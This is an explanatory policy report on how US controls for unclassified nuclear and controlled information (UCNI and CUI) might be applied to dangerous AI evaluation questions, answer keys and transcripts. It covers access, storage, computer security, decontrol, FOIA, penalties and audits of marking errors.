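The Department of Energy gives two less obvious examples of facilities that didn't qualify. Its Kansas City Plant made electronic and mechanical parts for nuclear weapons but used no special nuclear material. Yucca Mountain, the planned nuclear waste repository in Nevada, didn't qualify either, because storing nuclear material doesn't count as using it. A question about the weakest point in the repository's defences would therefore fail the subject test, regardless of the potential harm. The department accepted such gaps to limit how widely the label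 was used, and it can add a new kind of facility to the definitions only by amending the regulation.

### Judging harm and finding an authority

UCNI is a CUI category, but applying the UCNI label first requires a finding of harm, whereas designating information as CUI requires only an authority that covers it.

While the Bush administration was trying to standardise the older labels, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, pointed out that UCNI, unlike most of them, had a statute behind it and guidelines that set out exactly what it did and did not cover. It thought this would make UCNI particularly hard to fit into a uniform policy. UCNI is also far smaller than CUI, which applies across the executive branch. In 2008 the department estimated that fewer than five federal entities had access to UCNI documents.

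A harm test has a clear advantage for dangerous AI test questions. Congress could write a biological version of section 148 that covered information likely to significantly increase the chance that someone illegally produces a biological weapon. It would apply to a working production protocol in an answer key but not to most ordinary virology. The government can't use CUI to make that distinction unless another law already makes it.

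The nuclear exemption for basic science would work poorly for biology because it depends on the purpose of the research. A biologist may alter a virus purely to understand how it spreads, and the result would be basic science under the UCNI definition but might still be dangerous. A biological version would need to depend on what a reader could do with the information, regardless of the researcher's purpose.

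A test suite might contain three hundred questions about growing and handling viruses, none of which would significantly help anyone by itself, but the answers together could teach the subject well. The executive order on classification lets officials consider what a compilation reveals, but the UCNI criteria have no equivalent provision. A reviewer who checked each answer against the guidance separately could therefore release them all.

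CUI protects interests unrelated to weapons better than a harm test would. A company's private test on bread baking can probably qualify as proprietary information once the government holds a copy, but a harm test would not protect it, because its release would not help anyone steal plutonium. The harm test would also leave most scores public, since a score may embarrass a developer but contains no protocol or security plan. That would serve readers trying to judge a model's safety better than a CUI label, which might cover the whole file.

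Speed would be a problem for both schemes. An ordinary new CUI category has to wait for an authority. A scheme like UCNI would need a statute, a regulation and then detailed guidance, which would have to be updated as models gain new capabilities. A reviewer with a surprising new transcript might find nothing in the guidance that covered it.

The department has a temporary measure for documents that go outside the organisation for review. The sender writes "Protect as UCNI Pending Review" on the front, and the document is protected until an official decides. AI evaluators could use a similar marking while they work out whether a transcript is dangerous, but they would have to make sure that someone reviews each marked transcript and makes a decision. The department's earlier temporary stamp, "May Contain UCNI", was meant for the same purpose, and the department abolished it in 2008 after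 widespread misuse.

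## Who may see controlled material, and how it must be kept

Whoever holds a document marked CUI or UCNI has to decide who else may read it. Neither scheme requires a security clearance, so readers don't need a background investigation into matters such as their debts and foreign relatives. The holder decides based on the reason for sharing, and UCNI requires a stronger reason than CUI does.

### Lawful government purpose and need to know

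Under the CUI regulation, agencies should share CUI when this furthers a lawful government purpose, which means any activity or function that the government authorises or recognises as within its legal authority. Sharing must also comply with the law behind the category and with any limit in the document's banner. The purpose test is deliberately easy to meet, because poor communication between agencies was one of the problems that led to CUI. The holder doesn't have to show that the recipient needs the document.

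UCNI has a stricter need-to-know test, under which Department of Energy rules limit access to people who require the specific information for official duties or other government-authorised activities. Suppose an engineer at a national laboratory is writing a new AI test and wants to see how colleagues worded their questions about guards at a weapons plant. Reading those questions would probably further a lawful government purpose, but the engineer could write the new test without them and so has no need to know.

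Most readers of UCNI have what the department calls routine access. The Reviewing Official who finds UCNI in a document can share it with any eligible person who needs it, and that person can share it with others on the same terms. Eligible US citizens include employees of federal, state, local and tribal governments, members of Congress and their staff, emergency responders and government contractors. A company that needs UCNI to bid for a government contract can get it before winning the work. Members of an organisation with a formal government agreement also qualify, for example through a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together.

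A professor with no contract or agreement would have to apply for limited access. In the application, the professor must give their name, address, birthplace, birth date and citizenship, describe the information and why they want it, and accept the rules and penalties. A senior official then considers how sensitive the information is and how likely the professor is to leak it or use it illegally. The official must reply within 30 days, either with a decision or with a date for one.

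Someone with limited access can't pass the information to anyone else. This would rule out most AI testing, because an evaluator who runs a question on a commercial model also gives the question to the company that hosts it.

### Foreign nationals and other limits

An agency can narrow the audience for CUI by adding a limited dissemination control to the banner. Only the agency that designated the information may add one, so a contractor who wants a tighter limit has to ask. The National Archives approves the controls, and these are the main ones:

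| Marking | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| FED ONLY | Federal employees, including the armed forces |
| FEDCON | Federal employees, and contractors who need it for their contract |
| NOCON | No federal contractors, although state, local and tribal employees may |
| DL ONLY | Only the people or organisations on an accompanying list |
| REL TO | Only the United States and the named countries or organisations |
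| DISPLAY ONLY | Named foreign recipients may look at it but not keep a copy |
| NOFORN | No foreign governments, foreign organisations or people who aren't US citizens |

For a held-out test, DL ONLY seems the best fit, since the list could be limited to the evaluators and one model host. FED ONLY would keep the test away from all commercial hosts, which is safe but makes commercial models hard to test.

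CUI has no general ban on foreign readers. A French engineer working for a contractor may read ordinary CUI if the work requires it. A NOFORN marking would exclude the engineer, even if they were a permanent resident of the United States. Export law generally treats permanent residents like citizens, but showing controlled technology to other foreign nationals inside the country counts as an export and may need a licence. A team that checks only for green cards could therefore comply with export law and still break a NOFORN restriction.

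The UCNI rules allow non-citizens routine access if they work for the federal government or one of its contractors, or belong to an organisation with a formal agreement. They must still have a need to know the information, and the Secretary of Energy may impose extra controls on them. A foreign employee of a contractor can therefore qualify for routine access that is unavailable to an American professor with no government connection.

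The United Kingdom marks such information OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The marking identifies the more sensitive information within OFFICIAL, the lowest of three British classifications, below SECRET and TOP SECRET. Readers need a reason to see the information and normally a basic employment check, but not a formal security clearance. Officials apply the marking based on how much damage a leak could do, and don't need to find a statute that covers the subject. A British official could therefore mark a dangerous virology answer key OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE straight away, while an American official would first have to find a category for it in the CUI Registry.

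### Paper

The CUI regulation lets holders keep documents in a controlled environment, such as an office with restricted entry. Anywhere else, they must keep the documents under their direct control or behind at least one physical barrier, and a locked drawer is enough. They must also take reasonable care that nobody overhears them discussing the contents.

The UCNI rules are similar. Holders must keep control of a document while they use it and lock it in a cabinet or desk afterwards. In a secured area, they can leave it unlocked as long as an unauthorised person wouldn't come across it by accident. They can copy it without asking its author, but only as far as their duties require, and they must mark and protect each copy in the same way as the original.

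UCNI and CUI documents can both go by ordinary post. A UCNI document needs one opaque envelope marked "TO BE OPENED BY ADDRESSEE ONLY", and a CUI envelope must not show a CUI marking on the outside. Anyone sending UCNI by email or fax must encrypt it.

The rules for shredding differ more. The National Archives' 2019 guidance calls for CUI particles no larger than 1 mm by 5 mm if the holder shreds the paper once and does nothing else to it. The UCNI rule allows pieces a quarter of an inch wide and two inches long, about 64 times the area. Paper about guarding plutonium can therefore be shredded into larger pieces than a personnel file, probably because the Department of Energy wrote its rule in 2008, before CUI covered the whole executive branch.

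### Computers

Evaluators rarely print their transcripts, so the rules for computers matter much more to them than the rules for paper. Federal agencies protect CUI on their own systems under general federal security standards. NIST wrote a separate standard, Special Publication 800-171, for systems outside the federal government. Agencies apply it to companies and universities through contracts and other agreements.

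Revision 2 of the standard has 110 requirements in 14 families. NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024 with 97 requirements in 17 families. NIST merged many of the old requirements and added new ones, so Revision 3 is no easier to meet despite the lower number. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) lists software inventory, restrictions on system use and stronger access control among the new topics. For critical programmes or especially valuable material, agencies can add requirements from a companion standard, SP 800-172.

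Most of the requirements are ordinary good practice. An organisation must limit each account to what its user needs, require a second proof of identity besides a password, log who did what, control connections to outside systems, and wipe disks before throwing them away. The encryption requirement is stricter, because under Revision 2 the software must have passed a federal validation programme. Even a good product doesn't meet the requirement if nobody has submitted it for validation.

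Defence contractors have had to meet this standard since the end of 2017, but for years the Defense Department mostly relied on their own statements that they did. In 2019 it created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check compliance. Level 1 covers basic security for less sensitive contract information, Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of Revision 2, and Level 3 adds some requirements from SP 800-172.

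CMMC is still in its first phase, which has required contractors to assess themselves since November 2025. The second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many of them to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm, but the department suspended it on 13 July. According to Mayer Brown, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly, and cited prohibitive costs and a severe shortage of assessors. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion.

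The department then asked industry for comments and got more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. More than half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026). By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

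Defence contractors must still meet the Revision 2 standard during the pause in outside assessments, and the department still carries out some assessments of its own. But an agency that gives a contractor a dangerous answer key will often have only a self-assessment as evidence that the contractor's computers are secure.

UCNI has its own, much shorter computer rule. The 2022 edition allows UCNI on any system that is certified for classified information or that follows an appendix to a White House budget office circular on federal computer security. The rule cites a version of the circular that the budget office replaced in 2016. An evaluator outside the Department of Energy who can't meet a UCNI requirement can ask the department for a deviation, explaining why it is necessary and what equivalent protection the evaluator would provide. The department's classification office must decide within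 30 days.

### The pending rule for all contractors

Outside defence, the government has no standard contract clause for CUI. Mayer Brown notes that many civilian contractors have therefore worked without an equivalent of the defence rules. This matters for AI tests because NIST and its AI testing centre belong to a civilian department. The government has been trying to add a standard clause by amending the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its rulebook for buying goods and services.

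The FAR Council has published two drafts of its framework for controlled unclassified information (CUI). The first appeared in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). The law firm Wiley Rein compares the two drafts in *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026).

| | January 2025 draft | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 8 hours after discovery | 72 hours after discovery |
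| Incidents to report | Suspected and confirmed | Confirmed only |
| Deadline for reporting unmarked or mismarked CUI | 8 hours | 72 hours |
| Security standard | SP 800-171 Revision 2 | SP 800-171 Revision 3 |
| Staff training | As the agency specifies | The contractor can adapt it to its staff |

Under both drafts, the agency fills in a form to tell the contractor which CUI to expect and how to handle it. Both drafts cover contracts for commercial products and services, except those solely for off-the-shelf items.

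The January 2025 draft also barred contractors from using information from the government for their own purposes, whether or not it had a CUI marking, unless it was public or they had lawfully obtained it elsewhere. A developer with such a contract could not train a model on the government's test questions. This would protect a held-out test better than a CUI label, because it would also cover harmless questions that fit no CUI category.

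The government estimated that the January 2025 draft would cost the public $17.63 billion over ten years, with $2.28 billion in the first year and $1.71 billion in each later year. A small civilian contractor that was new to SP 800-171 would spend about $148,200 on labour and $27,500 on hardware and software in the first year, then about $103,800 a year. The first-year labour comes to 1,560 hours, or three quarters of one person's working year. A larger firm would spend $683,400 in the first year.

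The same draft puts the median cost of a cybersecurity incident at between $0.5 million and $1.6 million. Bringing 5,875 civilian contractors up to the standard and keeping them there would cost about $1.07 billion in each year after the first. To recover that sum, the rule would have to prevent roughly 670 to 2,100 median incidents a year, or one per contractor every three to nine years, which seems optimistic. But if someone stole a working protocol for a dangerous virus from an evaluator, most of the harm would fall on other people, and a typical estimate of what incidents cost businesses would probably miss it.

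These cost figures don't cover the June 2026 draft, which uses the newer security standard and drops some of the earlier duties. The government asked separately for comments on the paperwork the draft would create (Federal Register, 2026).

Industry groups disliked the 8-hour reporting deadline most, but some also object to 72 hours. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reports that the Aerospace Industries Association wants 30 calendar days because meeting a 72-hour deadline would be difficult and costly. The Chamber of Commerce complains that contractors would still have to report to different agencies instead of one central office. EDUCAUSE Review's *EDUCAUSE Encourages Continued Improvement of FAR CUI Requirements* welcomes some of the changes since the first draft but asks for more.

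For AI tests, 30 days would be too long. If an answer key leaks onto a public website, developers' web crawlers may well collect it within a month. An 8-hour deadline for suspected incidents would be too short, since a small team would have to report before it knew whether anything had leaked.

The rule was still not final when Starks wrote on 7 October 2026. Procurement lawyers thought it could be final as soon as the end of the year, and probably would be before President Trump's term ends. It is part of a rewrite of the government's whole purchasing rulebook, for which the government published a second batch of proposals on 18 September, according to Wiley Rein's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*.

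### One question through a test run

Suppose the June 2026 draft is in force and a civilian agency hires a team of six, two of whom aren't US citizens, to test three AI models. In one test question, the agency describes an unpatched flaw in software on its own network and tells the model to write code that exploits it. The question's banner is "CUI//ISVI", for Information Systems Vulnerability Information.

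When the question arrives, all six team members may read it if their work requires it, because the contract gives the team a lawful government purpose and the banner doesn't restrict access by foreigners. If the agency adds NOFORN, the two non-citizens may not read it. Small teams often keep everything in one shared code repository that every member can open, and saving the file there would break the restriction. If one of the non-citizens wrote the software that runs the tests, the other four would have to debug it without showing their colleague the question that made it crash.

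A question about guards at a weapons plant would be UCNI. The two non-citizens could still qualify for routine access as employees of a contractor, but only members who need to know that particular question could see it, which would exclude the person who only draws the charts.

The team's computers must meet SP 800-171, and any cloud service that holds the question must meet requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, the middle level of the government's security approval for cloud services. Personal laptops and ordinary file-sharing accounts would probably fail. If the team could not meet every requirement when it bid, it had to disclose the gaps and submit a plan for closing them. Based on the government's estimate for an average small business, the team would spend about $29,000 per member in the first year, before any model testing.

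The team is most likely to fail to protect CUI when it sends test questions to a model. When an evaluator uses a commercial model over the internet, each question goes to the company that runs the model. Encryption protects the question in transit, but the company ordinarily has to decrypt it before the model can process it, so the company is another recipient of the CUI.

The host also needs a lawful government purpose, which the test probably supplies. Its service must meet the FedRAMP requirement, and if the host is a subcontractor that handles CUI, the team must put the government's clause in the host's contract. Standard account terms are unlikely to contain that clause, and a large AI company may not negotiate with a customer of six people. Some developers offer models through approved government clouds, but unreleased models, which are often the ones most worth testing, may not be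 available there.

NOFORN would make this step even harder. The team would need to know whether any foreign employee of the host could read its requests, including engineers who investigate faults and staff who look for misuse. A request to write an exploit is the kind that a misuse filter flags for human review.

The number of copies also grows quickly. When a model works step by step, the test software usually resends the whole conversation at every step. If each of the three models gets ten attempts at the question, and each attempt takes twenty steps, the team would send the question to outside companies 600 times. Each request may leave a copy in the host's logs.

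A model with a search tool may paste part of a test question into a search engine, which discloses it to a company outside the contract. SP 800-171 requires the team to control connections to outside systems. The safe arrangement is to block the model's internet access except for addresses the team has approved. A team that lets the model browse freely to get its best performance would fail to meet this requirement, even if no staff member did anything unusual.

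Every saved transcript repeats the question, so it is CUI even if the model's answer is useless. If the answer works, the transcript also contains a new exploit that the team obtained on the agency's behalf. The agency's form specifies what the contractor must mark. Test software normally saves transcripts as plain data files without a CUI banner and may send copies to a separate service that displays them as charts and tables. The team would have to add the markings automatically and either stop using that service or check that it meets the cloud requirement.

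If the question were UCNI, a Reviewing Official would have to check each transcript before the team filed it. A small team is unlikely to have one, so it would have to send the transcripts out for review under the temporary marking. Thirty transcripts of twenty steps each would take the official some time to read.

**Grading the answers.** If another AI model does the grading, the team sends that model's host the question, the answer and the answer key. This can be a worse disclosure than the test itself, because the key is known to be correct. The grader's host must meet the same requirements as the test's host, which a team could easily overlook after arranging an approved service for the test. If the team pays an outside expert to grade instead, it must pass the CUI terms on to them, and a NOFORN limit would exclude a foreign specialist.

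**Reporting a mistake.** Suppose one of the six pastes a transcript into a chat channel that includes people from other projects. If someone without a lawful government purpose can read it, the team probably has an unauthorised disclosure and has 72 hours from discovery to report it. The team must also work out what CUI people could have seen, build a timeline of user activity and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, unless the government declines them sooner. A team without detailed logs couldn't do this, and some of the logs it needs may belong to the chat company.

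**Deleting the copies.** When the work ends, the team can wipe its own disks but not the hosts', and it may not know how long the hosts keep requests or backups. It would have to settle this before sending the first request, preferably by getting each host to agree not to keep any requests.

The team could avoid the model host by running the model on a secure machine in its own office, but only if the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has released the trained model for anyone to download. The agency could instead run the test on its own approved systems while the team works through remote desktops. The June 2026 draft exempts laptops that only show the remote screen and send back keystrokes and mouse movements, so the team would avoid much of the cost of securing its equipment. The agency would still have to find an approved host for each model, and under NOFORN the two non-citizens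 couldn't look at the screen.

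## How control ends, and what backs it up

The team of six would have to protect the hacking question, and every transcript that repeats it, until the agency that designated it as CUI decontrols it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, that decision belongs to the agency, which may choose who on its staff can make it. The team can ask for decontrol, but it can't lift the controls itself, even if it thinks the question has become harmless.

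### What ends CUI protection

Agencies should decontrol information "as soon as practicable" once it no longer needs protection. They can do this by making a decision, or control can end automatically when:

- the law, regulation or policy behind it no longer requires control
- the agency decides to publish the information
- the agency discloses it under a law such as FOIA and treats such disclosures as public releases
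- a date or event that the agency set in advance arrives

A fixed end date is the simplest option for holders. If a document lists 1 March 2027 as the date control ends, they can stop protecting it that day without asking anyone. If the agency chooses an event instead, any holder must be able to foresee the event and check that it has happened, without special access or knowledge. The agency should also name someone who can confirm it.

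But the regulation requires a date or event for ending control only "where feasible". If an agency leaves both out, no default period applies, and control continues until somebody acts. The list of triggers also cites the wrong paragraph for the rules on dates. The cited paragraph is about mixing CUI with classified information.

The National Archives stresses that decontrol doesn't authorise anyone to publish the information. Holders still have to follow the agency's policy on public release. They can usually leave old copies marked, but an evaluator who puts decontrolled questions into a new test must remove the markings.

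A leak doesn't end control either, and agencies must not decontrol something to hide a leak or avoid blame for it. If an answer key turns up on a public website, evaluators have to keep locking up their own copies even though anyone can read it online. Otherwise, a holder could escape the rules by leaking the document.

### UCNI and classified documents

Department of Energy rules set no expiry date for a UCNI marking, so it stays until an official removes it. A Reviewing Official or Denying Official must first find, based on the current guidance, that the document no longer contains UCNI. The official then crosses out the old markings and adds a new one with a name, organisation and date. If the document also concerns another agency, the official must consult that agency, and the Secretary of Energy settles any disagreement.

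The executive order on classification is stricter about dates. An official sets an end date at the start, and historically valuable records are automatically declassified at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agencies can exempt some records, including those that would help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction.

| Kind of control | End date set at the start? | If nobody acts |
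|---|---|---|
| CUI | Where feasible | Ends on the date, if there is one |
| UCNI | No | Continues |
| Classified under the executive order | Almost always | Ends on the date, unless an official extends it |
| Restricted Data | No | Continues |

An undated CUI document could therefore stay under control longer than a Secret document from the same day.

### Test questions that go stale

Even the ten-year default for classified information is a long time for an AI test. A hacking question loses most of its danger once people have fixed the flaw it describes, and a held-out test may be useless within months.

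CUI can handle this better than UCNI, but only if the agency plans for it when it writes the marking. For the hacking question, it could choose "90 days after the vendor publishes a fix". Any holder could check that date, and slower users would have time to install the fix. An event such as "when two models score above 95 percent" would break the rule if the scores were private. The agency could instead end control when it publicly announces that it has retired the test.

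Retiring the test would be a bad trigger for ending control of a working protocol for a dangerous virus, because the protocol would still be dangerous. The agency could set an early date for ending control of the harmless parts of the test and no date for the answer key. Any date is also partly a guess about future models. An answer with several missing steps may look safe today but become dangerous once a model can fill them in.

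For UCNI, an official has to reconsider the question, which may catch such a mistake. This review would be slow for a team that replaces its test questions every few months.

### Challenging a CUI designation

A holder who believes in good faith that a CUI designation is wrong should notify the agency that sent the document. If a different agency made the designation, the sender must pass the challenge on to it. eCFR's *CUI Program Management* requires the agency to acknowledge the challenge, say when it expects to answer, let the challenger explain the objection and identify the official who will decide. The agency must respond in a "timely" way, but the rule gives no number of days.

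While a challenge is pending, the holder should keep protecting the document as marked. A challenger who disagrees with the answer can take the dispute to the National Archives, which arbitrates, and then appeal through the director of the White House budget office to the President. Disputes over a test question are unlikely to go that far. If the document is part of a lawsuit involving the government, the court process determines who may see it.

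Agencies must let holders challenge anonymously and must protect them from retribution. Anonymity won't help much if only a few people have the document and one of them has already complained about it. The protection against retribution is also limited, because the CUI regulation creates no right enforceable against the government in court. An evaluator who loses a contract after a challenge would need another law to sue under. Existing whistleblower laws still apply, and a CUI marking doesn't change what they allow an employee to disclose.

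Only people who already have authorised access can use the process. A journalist or outside scientist who wants to see a controlled test has to file a FOIA request.

### What FOIA protects

A CUI marking does not exempt a record from FOIA. Under President Bush's 2008 policy, markings "may inform but do not control" the decision to release a record, as the Federation of American Scientists' *White House Issues Policy on “Controlled Unclassified Info”* noted. Under the current rule, to withhold a record, officials must find an exemption that covers its content, whether or not the record is marked.

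UCNI can be withheld under Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute protects. Section 148 refers to that exemption directly, according to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. The Department of Justice lists section 148 among the statutes courts have accepted for this purpose, in a group with the laws on Restricted Data and Safeguards Information. The one case it cites for the group, *Meeropol v. Meese* (1986), arose from a request for files on the Rosenberg spy case, so it is probably weak evidence about UCNI.

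Agencies cited this group 61 times in fiscal year 2025, including 15 times by the Department of Energy, according to the Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3*. The Defense Department cited its own UCNI statute six times. By comparison, agencies cited a statute on visa records 56,184 times.

A new secrecy law for dangerous biology would have to cite Exemption 3 to qualify under it, a requirement that the Department of Justice says applies to any statute passed after 28 October 2009. Agencies cited an existing law on biological agents and toxins eight times in 2025, but it covers only certain categories of information.

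The quickest way to add a biology category to the CUI Registry is a government-wide policy from the White House, but a policy is not a statute, so it can't support Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act. If no other exemption applied, officials could have to protect an answer key as CUI and still release it to anyone who requested it.

### One request under each scheme

Suppose a reporter asks the Department of Energy for a test set containing two questions. One is UCNI and asks where the guards are weakest at a real weapons plant. The other is CUI and asks a model to exploit an unpatched flaw in the department's network.

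A Denying Official can cite section 148 and Exemption 3 to withhold the guard question. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so the reporter might get the wording of the question without the answer. If the reporter sues, a judge can examine the material and make a new decision.

For the hacking question, officials first have to look for an exemption. The information security law behind the CUI category is on neither of the Justice Department's lists. Exemption 4 protects companies' trade secrets and confidential business information, but government staff wrote this question. Exemption 7 protects some law enforcement records, but a model test ordinarily isn't a law enforcement record.

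Before 2011, the department might have tried Exemption 2, which some courts applied to internal records that could help people break the law. That year, the Supreme Court limited the exemption to personnel matters in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, a case about explosives stored at a naval base. The department could still classify the question after receiving the request, but only if the question met the standard for classification and a senior official directed the decision. The best defence might be to fix the flaw before the reply is due, normally within 20 working days of receiving the request.

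If a company had supplied the test in confidence, Exemption 4 would probably protect it. A separate statute can also temporarily protect the results of joint research with a federal laboratory.

Releasing the question to the reporter would not necessarily end control inside the government. Unless the department treats FOIA disclosures as public releases, or decontrols the question separately, its staff must keep protecting their copies. The CUI rules don't bind the reporter, who could publish the question.

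### Penalties for UCNI

Anyone who breaks the UCNI rules can face a civil penalty of up to $337,966 for each violation. Congress set the maximum at $100,000 in 1981, and the Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024) raised it to the current figure on 27 December 2024. The budget office later told all executive agencies to cancel their 2026 adjustments because a government shutdown had left it without the inflation data it needed, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

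The Department of Energy's *Civil Penalty Tables* (2025) show that, in practice, the enforcement office rounds the maximum down to $337,000. The same tables list a maximum civil penalty of only $187,668 for contractors' classified security violations. Congress also set that penalty at $100,000, but not until 1999, so it has been adjusted for less inflation.

The rules forbid negligent as well as intentional transfers to unauthorised people, so an evaluator who carelessly pastes a UCNI transcript into the wrong chat channel might incur the civil penalty. The department must first send a notice describing the violation and the proposed penalty. If the evaluator doesn't reply within 30 days, the notice becomes final. An evaluator who replies can later ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, where the department has to prove its case. The judge considers how serious the violation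 was, how much the evaluator was to blame and whether the evaluator can afford to pay.

The department can also act before anyone breaks a rule. If someone's conduct creates a risk of losing UCNI, the Secretary can order them to correct it, and disobeying the order can bring the same civil penalty.

Criminal penalties require a wilful violation. The U.S. Code sets the maximum at two years in prison, a $5,000 fine, or both. For someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, the limits rise to 20 years and $20,000. The general federal sentencing law may allow larger fines, up to $250,000 for a person convicted of a felony. Passing on Restricted Data with the same intent can bring life imprisonment.

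### Enforcing CUI through contracts

There is no general fine or prison term for misusing CUI. Agency heads can discipline staff who misuse it, as far as other law already allows. If the law behind a category has its own penalties, as export control and UCNI do, those apply too. The CUI rules bind outsiders only through contracts and other agreements, so the usual remedies are to withhold payment, end the contract or bar the company from future ones.

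The False Claims Act gives the government a stronger remedy. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who knows about the false claim can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Since 2022, according to Starks, the government has increasingly used the law against contractors with poor computer security, and lawyers expect the pending CUI rule to expose more companies to liability under it.

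In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, would pay $4.6 million. The company had scored its own compliance with SP 800-171 at 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the correct score was −142, but it didn't update the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. It had also used an outside email host without making sure that the host met the FedRAMP Moderate requirement. An evaluator who sends CUI questions to a commercial model without checking the host could make a similar mistake.

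Universities can be liable too. Pennsylvania State University agreed in October 2024 to pay $1.25 million to settle a case about 15 contracts and subcontracts involving the Defense Department or NASA. The government alleged that the university had not put required security controls in place or followed its own plans for fixing the gaps. A former chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory brought the case and received $250,000.

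Contractors face penalties in these cases for misrepresenting their security. A contractor that honestly reports its weaknesses and then loses a dangerous answer key may have made no false claim.

### A researcher with no contract

Suppose an official emails a CUI answer key to an independent virologist for a second opinion, and the virologist posts it online. Agencies should make a written agreement "whenever feasible" before sharing CUI, but the official was in a hurry and didn't. The virologist doesn't work for the government and has made no claim for federal money, so unless another law covers the contents, the agency can do little except stop sending the virologist answer keys.

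If the document were UCNI, the virologist could face the civil penalty without having signed a contract. The UCNI rules apply to anyone with authorised access, and to anyone who gains or tries to gain access without authorisation.

For most held-out tests, the weaker CUI sanctions probably don't matter much. A researcher who leaks one is unlikely to be given another, and the agency can write new questions. A production protocol for a dangerous virus is different because nobody can take the protocol back once it has circulated. A fine wouldn't stop someone who wants to spread a weapon, but the risk of being fined might make a busy scientist check before uploading a folder.

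Heavy penalties can also make people afraid of breaking the rules by accident. In 1983 Stanford worried about being punished for unmarked UCNI on its own library shelves, and a researcher today might refuse to review a government test for a similar reason. Agencies can avoid much of this problem by getting a signed agreement before they share the material, so that the researcher knows and has accepted the rules. But if the virologist forwards the answer key to a friend who posts it, the agency has no agreement with the friend, whereas the UCNI rules would apply to both of them.

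## The record of inconsistent labelling

The rules on access, storage and penalties only work if documents carry the right label. An evaluator who receives an unmarked answer key may post it without realising it is CUI. If a harmless test arrives with a restrictive banner, the evaluator may have to withhold it from colleagues who need it. Auditors have examined federal labels repeatedly since 2006, and many of the problems they found before CUI have continued under it.

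### The labels that CUI replaced

In March 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published two reports on sensitive but unclassified information. For the first, GAO-06-385 (GAO 2006), it asked 26 agencies which labels they used and what rules applied to them. The agencies reported 56 labels, and one agency had 16, according to an extract published by the Federation of American Scientists. Most labels had no government-wide policy, so each agency set its own rules.

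More than half the agencies said they had trouble sharing the information. Most had no policy on who could apply a label, how to train those people or how to check their work, so they had no regular way of finding out how often people mislabelled documents. GAO's survey covered policies and did not measure this. GAO warned that the missing policies could lead agencies to restrict harmless material and to release sensitive material by accident. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to comment on the report, saying the subject was outside GAO's purview, and GAO disagreed.

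The second report, GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (GAO-06-369, 2006), covered two labels in more detail, comparing the Energy Department's Official Use Only with the Defense Department's For Official Use Only (FOUO). It found that both departments' guidance was unclear in key respects, and that neither department required training or oversaw how staff used its label.

Later that year GAO looked at how the same two departments handled classified information. The Center for Effective Government's *Reports Show the Good and Bad in Agency Classification Procedures* (2006) noted that GAO praised Energy's "systematic training, comprehensive guidance, and rigorous oversight". GAO criticised Defense for weak oversight. Energy evidently knew how to run a labelling system well but hadn't made the same effort for unclassified documents.

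In May 2009 President Obama said there were more than 107 labels, with over 130 different procedures for applying them or handling the labelled documents. He set up a task force, which reviewed the problem for 90 days. The CUI Task Force (2009) listed the labels in an appendix that it called partial, and FAS's *New Framework Proposed for “Sensitive” Govt Info* gives the total as 117. That is about twice GAO's count from three years earlier, probably because GAO counted only what 26 agencies reported, while the task force considered the whole executive branch.

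### Marking errors under CUI

The Defense Department adopted CUI in March 2020. The Senate Armed Services Committee later asked the department's Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog, to check how well staff were using it. The resulting *Audit of the DoD’s Implementation and Oversight of the Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) covered ten military commands and offices and three contractors.

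Nine of the ten gave the auditors documents that contained CUI. The tenth, Space Command, had no CUI programme yet. The auditors checked 300 of the 5,527 documents and found that 139 (46 percent) had no CUI header and footer. They also found that 145 (48 percent) had no designation indicator, a block on the first page that names the responsible office, the category and any limit on who may read the document.

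The auditors also chose 370 people, picked a random date for each, and searched the e-mails each person had sent that day for terms such as "CUI" and "FOUO". This produced 31 e-mails to check, of which 27 lacked the CUI header and footer and 13 lacked the designation indicator. The search would probably have missed sensitive e-mails whose senders never thought about labels, so the audit provides little evidence of how common such e-mails are.

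Of 372 people whose training records the auditors checked, 84 had no current certificate. Half of those 84 worked at Space Command. It would be natural to blame the marking errors on poor training, but the results for individual units don't fit that explanation well:

| Unit | Documents with no designation indicator | Staff with no current certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Army Combined Arms Support Command | 44 of 44 | 2 of 44 |
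| Navy Carrier Strike Group One | 32 of 36 | 2 of 30 |
| Air Force 363d Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Wing | 34 of 45 | 4 of 44 |
| Special Operations Command headquarters | 3 of 24 | 11 of 45 |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | 2 of 43 | 10 of 45 |

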